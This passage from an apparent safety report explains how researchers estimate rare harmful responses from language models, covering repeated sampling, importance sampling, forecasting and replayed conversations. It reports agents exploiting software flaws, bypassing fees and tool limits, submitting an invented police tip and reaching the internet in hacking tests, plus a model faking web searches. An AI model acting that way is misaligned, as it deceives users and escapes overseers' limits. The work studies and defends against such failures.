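Suppose a specification tells a model to respect people's own judgement and to protect third parties from loss. Both principles apply to the till question, but together they don't determine an answer. Training with a small β would still make the model strongly favour one answer, and which one would depend on slight differences in reward that appear nowhere in the specification. The model's explanation may not show which principle determines its answer either. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the models' explanations covered on average 86% of the relevant values, counting both sides of each dilemma equally, before arriving at the recommendation they nearly always gave.

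### When every copy makes the same mistake

Millions of people may consult copies of one model, so a repeatable mistake reaches all of them. A physician with unusual priorities affects only their own patients, who can ask another doctor for a second opinion, but asking another copy of the same model provides very little of one. When Jiang and colleagues compared each model's own responses to the same open-ended request, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They warn that combining different models may not provide real diversity either. Sameness does help developers, because a repeatable fault they find in one copy is present in all of them.

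How alike different models are seems to depend on the question. Jiang and colleagues pooled 25 models' responses to each request and found that the 50 most similar responses came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable and 1 if they had nothing in common, so eight is somewhat closer to the result for distinct models. On the Swiss questionnaire, 19 leading models agreed with one another more (92.3%) than members of parliament agreed with colleagues in their own party (88.6%). Chandak and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in the variety of clinical priorities between their 12 models and the physicians.

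For safety, it matters more whether models make the same mistakes than whether they use the same metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap was substantial, and higher among more accurate models. Some of it may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which could mislead people too. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which a developer needs to know before using one model to check another.

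Suppose ten reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a piece of software. If their misses are independent, the probability that all ten miss a given fault is 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion. If the reviewers are identical and miss the same faults, the probability is one in ten, the same as with a single reviewer.

Even a small overlap in the faults that reviewers miss makes the calculation badly wrong. Suppose no reviewer ever notices 1% of faults, and each reviewer independently misses about 9.1% of the rest, which keeps the individual miss rate at 10%. Two reviewers then both miss a fault 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% if they were fully independent, a difference that a modest test could fail to detect. All ten miss it 1% of the time, which is 100 million times the independent figure. Testing reviewers in pairs is therefore a poor way to judge how safe ten of them are together.

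Ten copies of one model can behave like independent reviewers if each misses faults at random, because one copy may catch what another missed. But if the model always misses the same tenth of the faults, all ten copies will miss them. Narrowing a model can turn the first kind of error, variance, into the second, bias.

If one alarm is enough to stop a release, a fault gets through only when every copy of the model misses it. When a varied model catches a fault 40% of the time, ten copies all miss it with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If training concentrates the model on its most common verdict, every copy misses the fault every time. The same training helps with a fault that the varied model catches 60% of the time, but it only lowers the chance that all ten copies miss it from about 0.01% to zero. The varied copies would probably raise more false alarms, which is the main reason a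 developer might still prefer the narrow ones.

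## Rare harmful responses to a single repeated prompt

Suppose a model answers the till question harmlessly 9,999 times in 10,000 and recommends blackmail once. It is repeatable by any ordinary standard, but if people ask it the question a million times a day, it recommends blackmail about a hundred times a day. Query risk is the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. For a prompt x it is

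R(x) = Σ p(y | x) h(y)

where p is the distribution of the model under test, and h(y) is 1 if a judge classifies response y as harmful and 0 otherwise.

### What a clean test rules out

If the query risk is R, the chance that n independent samples are all harmless is (1 − R)^n. The 95% upper bound on R is the value at which all n samples would be harmless only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − R)^n = 0.05 gives R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 1,000 harmless samples, the bound is still about three in a thousand, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million harmless samples. For the till question, 300 harmless samples are enough to rule out Model 1's blackmail rate of one in a hundred, but ruling out Model 3's rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000.

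Many safety tests take a single response to each prompt, often by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This shows the model's typical behaviour but almost nothing about its rare responses. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) argues that such deterministic tests are insufficient. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Models flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4% at a temperature of 1 and 7.8% at a temperature of 0. The paper therefore recommends a temperature of 0 where safety is critical, but this isn't possible with models that accept only the default setting.

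### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test misses when it takes only one answer per request. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, without adding jailbreaks. They gave each request to five safety-trained open models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. A small judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

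| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, that is an increase from one request to 56. The models' ranking also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when Angell and colleagues drew few samples per request, but less safe when they drew more than about 1,000.

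The last column gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request that produced one harmful answer counts the same as one that produced 5,000. A request with a query risk of one in 1,000 is practically certain to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. The chance is 63% at a risk of one in 10,000 and about 10% at one in 100,000, so the column is roughly the share of requests with a query risk above one in 10,000. The other 82% of requests to Olmo are not known to be safe, since 10,000 harmless answers are still consistent with a risk of three in 10,000.

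Taking the worst of so many samples also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo's rate of 17.9% limits how much these mistakes can explain, because a false-alarm rate above about one in 50,000 would have pushed it higher. Unless the judge is much worse at scoring the other models' refusals, most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74% is real, though some of the harm may be mild. One answer that scored 0.75 gave general information on how people produce fake identity documents, after warning that doing so is illegal. The judge can also miss harm, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful responses that the judge doesn't detect.

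All five models are small by current standards and answer without reasoning first, and the tests covered only single questions. These figures don't establish how large the tail of harmful responses is for a frontier model.

### Estimating a risk from fewer samples

Measuring a risk of one in a million by ordinary sampling takes millions of responses to every prompt. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing from a different model, called the proposal, that gives harmful responses more often, and then correcting for the difference. Let q be the proposal's distribution. Leaving out x for brevity, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(y), gives

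R = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's responses, so n samples y₁, …, yₙ from the proposal give the estimate

R̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] h(yᵢ)

The estimate weights each harmful sample by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal can produce every harmful response that the tested model can, each term has expected value R, so the estimate is unbiased.

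Suppose the tested model recommends blackmail once in 10,000 responses and the proposal does so half the time, with the same mixture of wordings among the blackmail responses. Each blackmail response has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the proposal will recommend blackmail, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of about 4%. Ordinary sampling would need about five million responses to be that precise, and 500 ordinary samples would contain no blackmail 95% of the time.

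Real proposals reduce the number of samples needed by much less, because their harmful responses differ from the tested model's and the sample weights vary widely. Angell and colleagues used a version of the tested model altered to refuse less often, blended with the original to keep its responses realistic. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), on 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The reduction in samples was largest where the behaviour was rarest. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

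Angell and colleagues checked only some of their estimates against ordinary sampling. They compared the estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Even with ten harmful answers in 10,000, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. Some of their published estimates are far smaller, down to five in a trillion, and no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm a rate that low.

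### How rewording changes the risk

Estimates that took less compute allowed Angell and colleagues to test whether rewording a request changes its risk. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 plain rewordings of each request. It refused to reword four requests, which left 309. The estimated risk often shifted by several orders of magnitude, even though the rewordings were not meant to trick the models. The table gives the results for one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

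| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 0.45 |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the change, so the researchers checked the result with ordinary sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 responses to the original and 100 to its riskiest rewording. Rewording raised the share of requests with at least one harmful response from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. At least one rewording changed the request by dropping the second of its two parts, but real users often make similar slips.

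Small differences in reward between wordings could explain such shifts, since the tilted target magnifies them. At β = 0.01, a change of about 0.12 in the reward gap between refusing and complying would raise Phi-4's risk from one in a million to 19%. Nobody has tested whether the reward models behind these systems vary that much between wordings.

A low query risk is therefore a fact about one exact string of text. A developer who had somehow confirmed Phi-4's one in a million would still have learned little about people who ask for the same thing in other words. (Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts.)

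### Sampling the rare responses themselves

A developer who knows that a model recommends blackmail once in 100,000 responses will also want to read some of those responses, to find out what form they take and what sets them off. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compare methods for producing such examples cheaply. If S is the set of responses that show the behaviour, the goal is to sample from

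p_S(y) = p(y)/p(S) for y in S, and 0 otherwise

which is the model's own distribution over those responses. It is also the ideal proposal for importance sampling. Every harmful response would have the same weight, R, so a single sample would give the exact answer.

To find the true distribution of responses, Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses to each of 20 real user prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. They labelled all one billion for seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as profanity, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins. From the 140 prompt-behaviour pairs they chose 21 tasks, in which the behaviour's probability ranged from about 10^-5 to 10^-1. On each task, a sampler had to produce the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses, using no more than twice the usual compute per response.

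They scored each sampler on both directions of KL divergence between the target, p_S, and the distribution of the sampler's own hits, q_S. Here forward KL measures how well the sampler covers the target, and reverse KL measures how realistic its responses are. Suppose 70% of a model's blackmail responses are open threats and 30% are tactful hints, while one in a million is a crude caricature of a villain.

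| | Open threats | Tactful hints | Caricatures | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own blackmail | 0.70 | 0.30 | 10^-6 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow sampler | almost 1 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Unrealistic sampler | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 2.3 | 12.1 |

Someone who studied only the narrow sampler's output would find it realistic but never learn about the tactful hints. The unrealistic sampler produces both real forms, but they are hard to find among the caricatures, and a developer might spend months training against villains that the model almost never imitates.

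Poor coverage also distorts estimates of risk. Suppose the narrow sampler almost always recommends blackmail, and a tester draws 1,000 responses from it. No tactful hint appears in about 99.9% of such runs, and the estimate is 70% of the true risk. In the rest, a hint appears with an enormous weight, and the estimate is about 300 times too high. The estimator is unbiased, since its average over all runs is correct, but almost every tester who uses it will underestimate the risk.

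No method that Xun and colleagues tested reproduced the rare responses faithfully with little compute. The low-compute methods, which either wrote a system prompt asking for the behaviour or altered the model's activations, stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Using a mixture of up to 16 prompts improved coverage without making the responses less realistic, but a large gap remained. SFT on true examples kept improving and overtook the low-compute methods after about a million runs. Most of that compute goes to finding the examples by ordinary sampling, which such a sampler is meant to avoid. Almost none of the more elaborate training methods from earlier work beat plain SFT with the same compute.

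On one profanity task, SFT reached a forward KL of 3.1 and a reverse KL of 4.3, while the best prompt-selection method had about 25 for both. As a rough rule, the number of draws needed to estimate the risk accurately is e^(forward KL) divided by the share of the sampler's responses that show the behaviour. A forward KL of 25 therefore requires tens of billions of draws even if every response contains profanity, whereas ordinary sampling finds a profane response about once in 18,000 draws. Across the 21 tasks, the average error of the better low-compute methods levelled off at a factor of 20 to 90, while SFT at its largest budget was off by a factor of about four. Samplers that had too few draws by this rule mostly underestimated the risk.

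This doesn't refute Angell and colleagues' results, which agreed with ordinary sampling where they could check. Weakening refusals may also be easier than eliciting goblins. Xun and colleagues found that altering activations always passed the 10% threshold for some behaviours and never for others, regardless of how rare the behaviours were. Angell and colleagues also blend with the original model, which brought every method Xun and colleagues tried it on closer to the target. Still, an unverified estimate of five in a trillion is more likely to be too low than too high.

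Text searches and 50-token answers differ greatly from real harm, so Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that need a model as judge, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. When asked how to excel in life without being genetically gifted, Qwen3.5-0.8B directly encouraged the user to commit suicide in about one response in 4,500. Every sampling method did worse on these two behaviours than on the main tasks. The methods that use little compute also remained far from the target on two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

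### Do training objectives leave different tails?

Angell and colleagues show that models still have a tail of harmful responses after safety training, as one would expect from a finite reward gap. Their results don't show which training objectives leave larger tails. Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ in their pretraining, their safety data and every later stage of training, so we can't attribute Olmo's lower figure to the direction of a KL divergence.

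Some developers choose the direction of KL divergence with safety in mind. *SafeSteer* (2026) trains with reverse KL on the grounds that a mode-seeking objective will drive the model towards a single, explicit refusal. This rationale is not evidence that training eliminates rare harmful responses. A model could refuse in the same words nearly every time and still comply once in 10,000 responses.

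In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared forward and reverse KL with everything else held fixed. They trained Qwen3-0.6B to match a copy of itself, the teacher, that was instructed to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Averaged over three tests, 11.8% of answers were harmful after training with forward KL, 13.6% with reverse KL, and 15.4% with an equal mixture of the two. The models refused 10.3%, 8.5% and 6.4% of harmless requests, respectively. Fu and colleagues suggest that forward KL suppresses harmful responses more aggressively because it covers more of the teacher's behaviour. But the mixture produced more harmful answers than either direction alone, and one would expect it to fall between them if direction were the main cause. The tests also used greedy decoding, so they compare only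 each model's most likely answer and don't measure rarer ones.

A training objective can also target the most harmful responses directly. Safe RLHF, an existing method, maximises helpfulness while limiting the average harm score, so it treats 99 responses that score 0 and one that scores 100 the same as a hundred that each score 1. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replaced this limit with a constraint on the whole distribution of harm scores, which can give extra weight to the worst ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with a version that counted only the worst scores, harm in that range was lower than with Safe RLHF, though average harm was slightly higher. The share of safe responses rose from 93% to 97%, according to the same harm model they had used in training. Both methods kept the usual reverse-KL penalty, so the improvement came from the change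 in the harm constraint. The worst scores here are the upper part of the distribution across all prompts, and they are far more common than the events that Angell and colleagues estimate.

The closest thing to a comparison of rare responses under repeated sampling comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular information. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on facts about fictional authors, applied several unlearning methods and drew 200 answers to each question. The table gives the average chance that a single answer, or at least one of 128, reveals the fact at a temperature of 1 without truncation.

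| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 24.6% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| Partial model collapse | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 4.1% |

A model never trained on the facts still reaches 62%, presumably because 128 guesses at an invented author's field of study will often include the right one, so much of the last column reflects guessing. The ranking changes with the number of answers, as it did for harmful requests. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in one answer but slightly more often in 128.

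NPO trains against the unwanted answers, and the entropy penalty also makes the model's output more deterministic. Adding the penalty slightly increased leakage here. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment* had reported a substantial improvement from a related method that also adjusted the temperature, so the evidence on whether more deterministic output alone reduces leakage is mixed.

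Partial model collapse, by contrast, deliberately narrows a model's answers and leaks much less. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sample the model's answers to a sensitive question, favour those least like its original answer, and fine-tune the model on them. The model then mostly gives answers that omit the sensitive fact, though some are hallucinations or gibberish. In their own tests, this lowered the worst leak among 100 samples much more than most other methods did. Fine-tuning on a fixed "I don't know" also reduced leaks under sampling, but much of the information came back when they forced the model to begin with "The answer is:". They found that partial model collapse caused little loss of general ability, but in Reisizadeh and colleagues' comparison, the model's score on facts it was supposed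 to keep fell from 0.37 to 0.24.

RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, samples the current model many times, collects the answers that leak and trains the model against them. It had the lowest leakage, and the model kept the other facts, although the researchers selected leaks with the same kind of measure they used in the final test. Its success fits the earlier account of on-policy training, in which a rare response gets no direct penalty until someone finds it.

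Leakage also depended on the sampling settings. With top-p set to 0.2, it hardly rose with more answers, even at a temperature of 1, whereas without truncation it rose even at a temperature of 0.2. However, a top-p of 0.2 is close to greedy decoding, and the usual settings keep many more of the less likely tokens.

None of these studies varies only the direction of the KL and then measures query risk. Such an experiment would train copies of one model on the same safety data with different KL directions, match them on how often they usually refuse, and sample each many times on the same harmful requests. A million responses to a prompt would contain about a hundred harmful ones at a risk of 10^-4 and about ten at 10^-5, which is enough to distinguish the two risks. Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses for each of their prompts, so the experiment is feasible for a small model.

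## Rare failures across many users and situations

A deployed model answers millions of different prompts, and its query risk varies from one to the next. If π(x) is the share of all prompts that are x, and R(x) is the query risk of x, the average risk is

R̄ = Σ π(x) R(x)

This average is the share of all responses that will be harmful, but it doesn't show which prompts produce them. A model that fails once in a million responses whatever the prompt has the same average as a model that always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest.

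| | Uniform risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| Chance that a prompt that has just failed will fail again | 10^-6 | 1 |
| Chance of finding a failure with 1,000 random prompts, asked 10,000 times each | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| Chance of finding a failure with 10 million random prompts, asked once each | 99.995% | 99.995% |

Testers who repeat a small set of prompts many times will find the uniform risk and almost certainly miss the concentrated one. If they try ten million prompts once each, they will probably find either risk, but they won't know which kind they have found until they repeat the prompts that produced failures.

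The two risks need different remedies. Once developers have found the prompt that always fails, they can train against it or block it. A uniform risk has no such prompt, so they have to screen every response or make harm less likely on all prompts. A concentrated risk is also more sensitive to changes in what people ask. If someone posts the failing prompt online and its share of traffic rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the average risk rises a thousandfold, while a uniform risk stays the same.

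### How narrowing can concentrate the risk

Training toward the tilted target could turn a risk spread over all prompts into one concentrated on a few. Suppose the reference model recommends blackmail in 1% of its responses to a million equally common workplace questions. The reward model scores blackmail at 0 and other advice at 1, except on one question, where a fault raises blackmail's score to 1.1.

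| | Risk on ordinary questions | Risk on the faulty question | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 4.6 × 10^-7 | 2.7% | 4.9 × 10^-7 |
| Target at β = 0.01 | 4 × 10^-46 | 99.6% | 1.0 × 10^-6 |

At β = 0.01, the target is almost perfectly safe on 999,999 questions and almost certain to recommend blackmail on the remaining one. Its average risk is ten thousand times lower than the reference model's, but about twice as high as at β = 0.1. Past a certain point, lowering β further removes only negligible harm on the 999,999 questions and makes blackmail more likely on the remaining one.

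A real training run would rarely reach this exact outcome, because it would probably never include a question that makes up a millionth of the traffic. The model would have to learn the fault from similar questions. But reward models make systematic mistakes, and training can reinforce a fault many times when it covers a whole type of question.

### Estimating failure over artificial prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property, given a formally specified distribution of inputs, even when that probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. They were concerned that inputs that are rare in training can become common in use, especially when attackers look for them.

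They studied a very simple case, using models with one, two or four layers that always gave the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as fragments of Python code, and the rare event was the model choosing one particular token. They picked tokens with true probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they had measured with about four billion samples, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would have less than a 1% chance of encountering an event of probability 10^-7.

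Importance sampling, applied here to inputs instead of responses, gave the best estimates. Activation extrapolation did less well but still beat ordinary sampling. It fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because importance sampling works only if a search can find inputs that cause the failure. If a model fails only on an input that nobody can find, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero.

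A later method, RareTrap, needs no access to a model's weights and can be applied to full-sized commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tested it on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. RareTrap draws a random vector, maps it to a string of tokens using the vocabulary of a separate model, and sends that string as the prompt. It then searches for increasingly severe behaviour in stages, keeping the prompts with the most extreme responses and generating variations on them. If each stage keeps the top tenth, and 40 of 200 prompts produce responses that exceed the severity limit after three stages, the estimated probability of such a response is 0.1³ × 40/200, or 0.0002.

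Eshra and colleagues measured very long answers and endless repetition, which waste computing power but are not otherwise dangerous. Both suit the method because they come in degrees. An answer of 5,000 tokens is a step towards one of 10,000, while a model that switches abruptly from refusing to complying has no intermediate steps for the method to use. The probabilities also varied substantially with the model that supplied the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues describe them as reference measures for comparing models under the same conditions, and caution against reading them as rates in deployment.

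### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used more realistic prompts and asked how high the query risk of the worst prompt would be. They call query risk "elicitation probability." A test on 1,000 prompts may include none with a high query risk, but the highest risks in the test show how quickly the maximum is likely to grow as more people use the model.

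The method starts by converting each query risk p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score has no upper or lower limit, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, the largest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. Under it, the share S of prompts that score above ψ satisfies, for high enough scores,

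ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n prompts should score about as high as the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting the score back into a probability gives

−ln p_n = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, −ln p_n shrinks as a power of n, and the highest expected risk moves towards 1.

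Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, −ln p is 12 for the top 1% of prompts and 9 for the top 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln p by 0.75.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Expected risk of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.80 | 1 in 45 |

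The tester would most likely have seen no harm from a single response to each of the 1,000 prompts. But the forecast is that, among a million users, at least one would send a prompt that fails about once in 45 attempts.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a revealing keyword within it, because this takes only one run of the model. They compared the extreme-value method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives their average logarithmic errors as factors.

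| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts with a risk above a chosen threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from a test of 1,000 prompts | 20 | 320 |

In the top row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so a minority of very bad misses must account for much of the typical error of 50. Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates, and the extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

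The last row of the table covers risk that can't be seen from any single prompt. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − 10^-5)^500,000, or 99.3%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that an attacker who kept trying could obtain harmful information even though any given request usually failed.

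They also ran two tests closer to ordinary use. In one, they sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each request and counted those that contained the keyword. Forecasts of the highest risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, and three times out of four they correctly predicted whether it would pass 50%. In the other, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts, the instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points, and 14 on questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed the model past 50%.

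These forecasts covered sets of prompts at most about a thousand times larger than the test. A deployment with billions of prompts would need a much longer extrapolation from the same ten points. In one application, Jones and colleagues found that overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. The researchers also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, which is false if attackers adapt to the model.

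The method also assumes that risk varies smoothly across prompts, with the worst prompts at the far end of the range. If a model always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others, a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly include only prompts with zero risk, leaving nothing to extrapolate from. A deliberately planted trigger could create this pattern. Extreme narrowing might too, since it pushes each prompt's risk of failure towards 0 or 1. Ordinary post-training does not seem to go that far, because the forecasts held up reasonably well for both the base and the post-trained models.

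### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried using real conversations instead of invented prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next response. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The share of bad responses is a direct forecast of how often users will see them. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

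For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. Knowledge of the outcomes could not have influenced these forecasts, but they are not strictly pre-release predictions.

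Across three releases, forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were correct in 7 of 13.

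The simulation had more trouble beating a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories and worse in the other nine, with no significant overall advantage (p = 0.66). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed. Developers most need to know about these categories, but they can't tell in advance which ones they will be.

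The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to mismatches between the simulation and the production environment. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the responses, which they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

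Calculator hacking is also the only new kind of misbehaviour that the simulation is known to detect. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of simulated responses would have found it before that model's release. But the team ran this audit only in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

One advantage of replayed conversations over ordinary safety tests is that the model has little reason to think it is being tested. When asked to identify evaluations, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the material from each group of traditional tests as an evaluation, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

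Even an audit of real conversations can miss very rare behaviour. An audit of roughly 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4's traffic after release had a detection limit of about 0.003%, or one response in 35,000, for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour at the limit should appear about 20 times, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They chose this margin so that the chance of missing any of up to ten new behaviours would be at most 5%. Under the same assumption, an audit of 700,000 simulated responses would have the same limit. In a service that gives 100 million responses a day, a behaviour just below the limit could still occur nearly 3,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably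 not appear in a simulation of one million.

The model answers each conversation only once, so the result is an average over conversations. A rate of one in 35,000 could mean a slight risk in every conversation or near-certain failure in a few situations. Resampling the few conversations that went wrong would help distinguish these possibilities and would take little compute.

The main study left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model simulated the tools' responses. When that model could consult the code, the original session and past tool responses, a judge trying to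 pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

### Incidents in 2026

Several failures by AI agents reached real systems in 2026 and can be roughly compared with these estimates. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. According to Park's Korean-language summary of the report (2026), one of Anthropic's models submitted an invented tip through a police form about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact.

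There are four categories of action, but that number doesn't measure how often the actions occurred. According to Park's summary, Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour, and its staff found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts from July onwards. They began with cybersecurity tests, then widened the search to other tests and milder incidents, and were still looking in October. The number of cases found therefore depends on how widely people have looked as well as on what the models did. Calculating a risk would require the number of runs in which a model met a similar obstacle, including all those in which it stopped.

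For a set of more serious incidents, it is clearer how many cases were checked. These incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Fortune (2026) reported that in July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, one of which involved four runs. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from a set of transcripts that the July search had missed, and reported that a scan of 481 million transcripts had found no others as severe. In all four incidents, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

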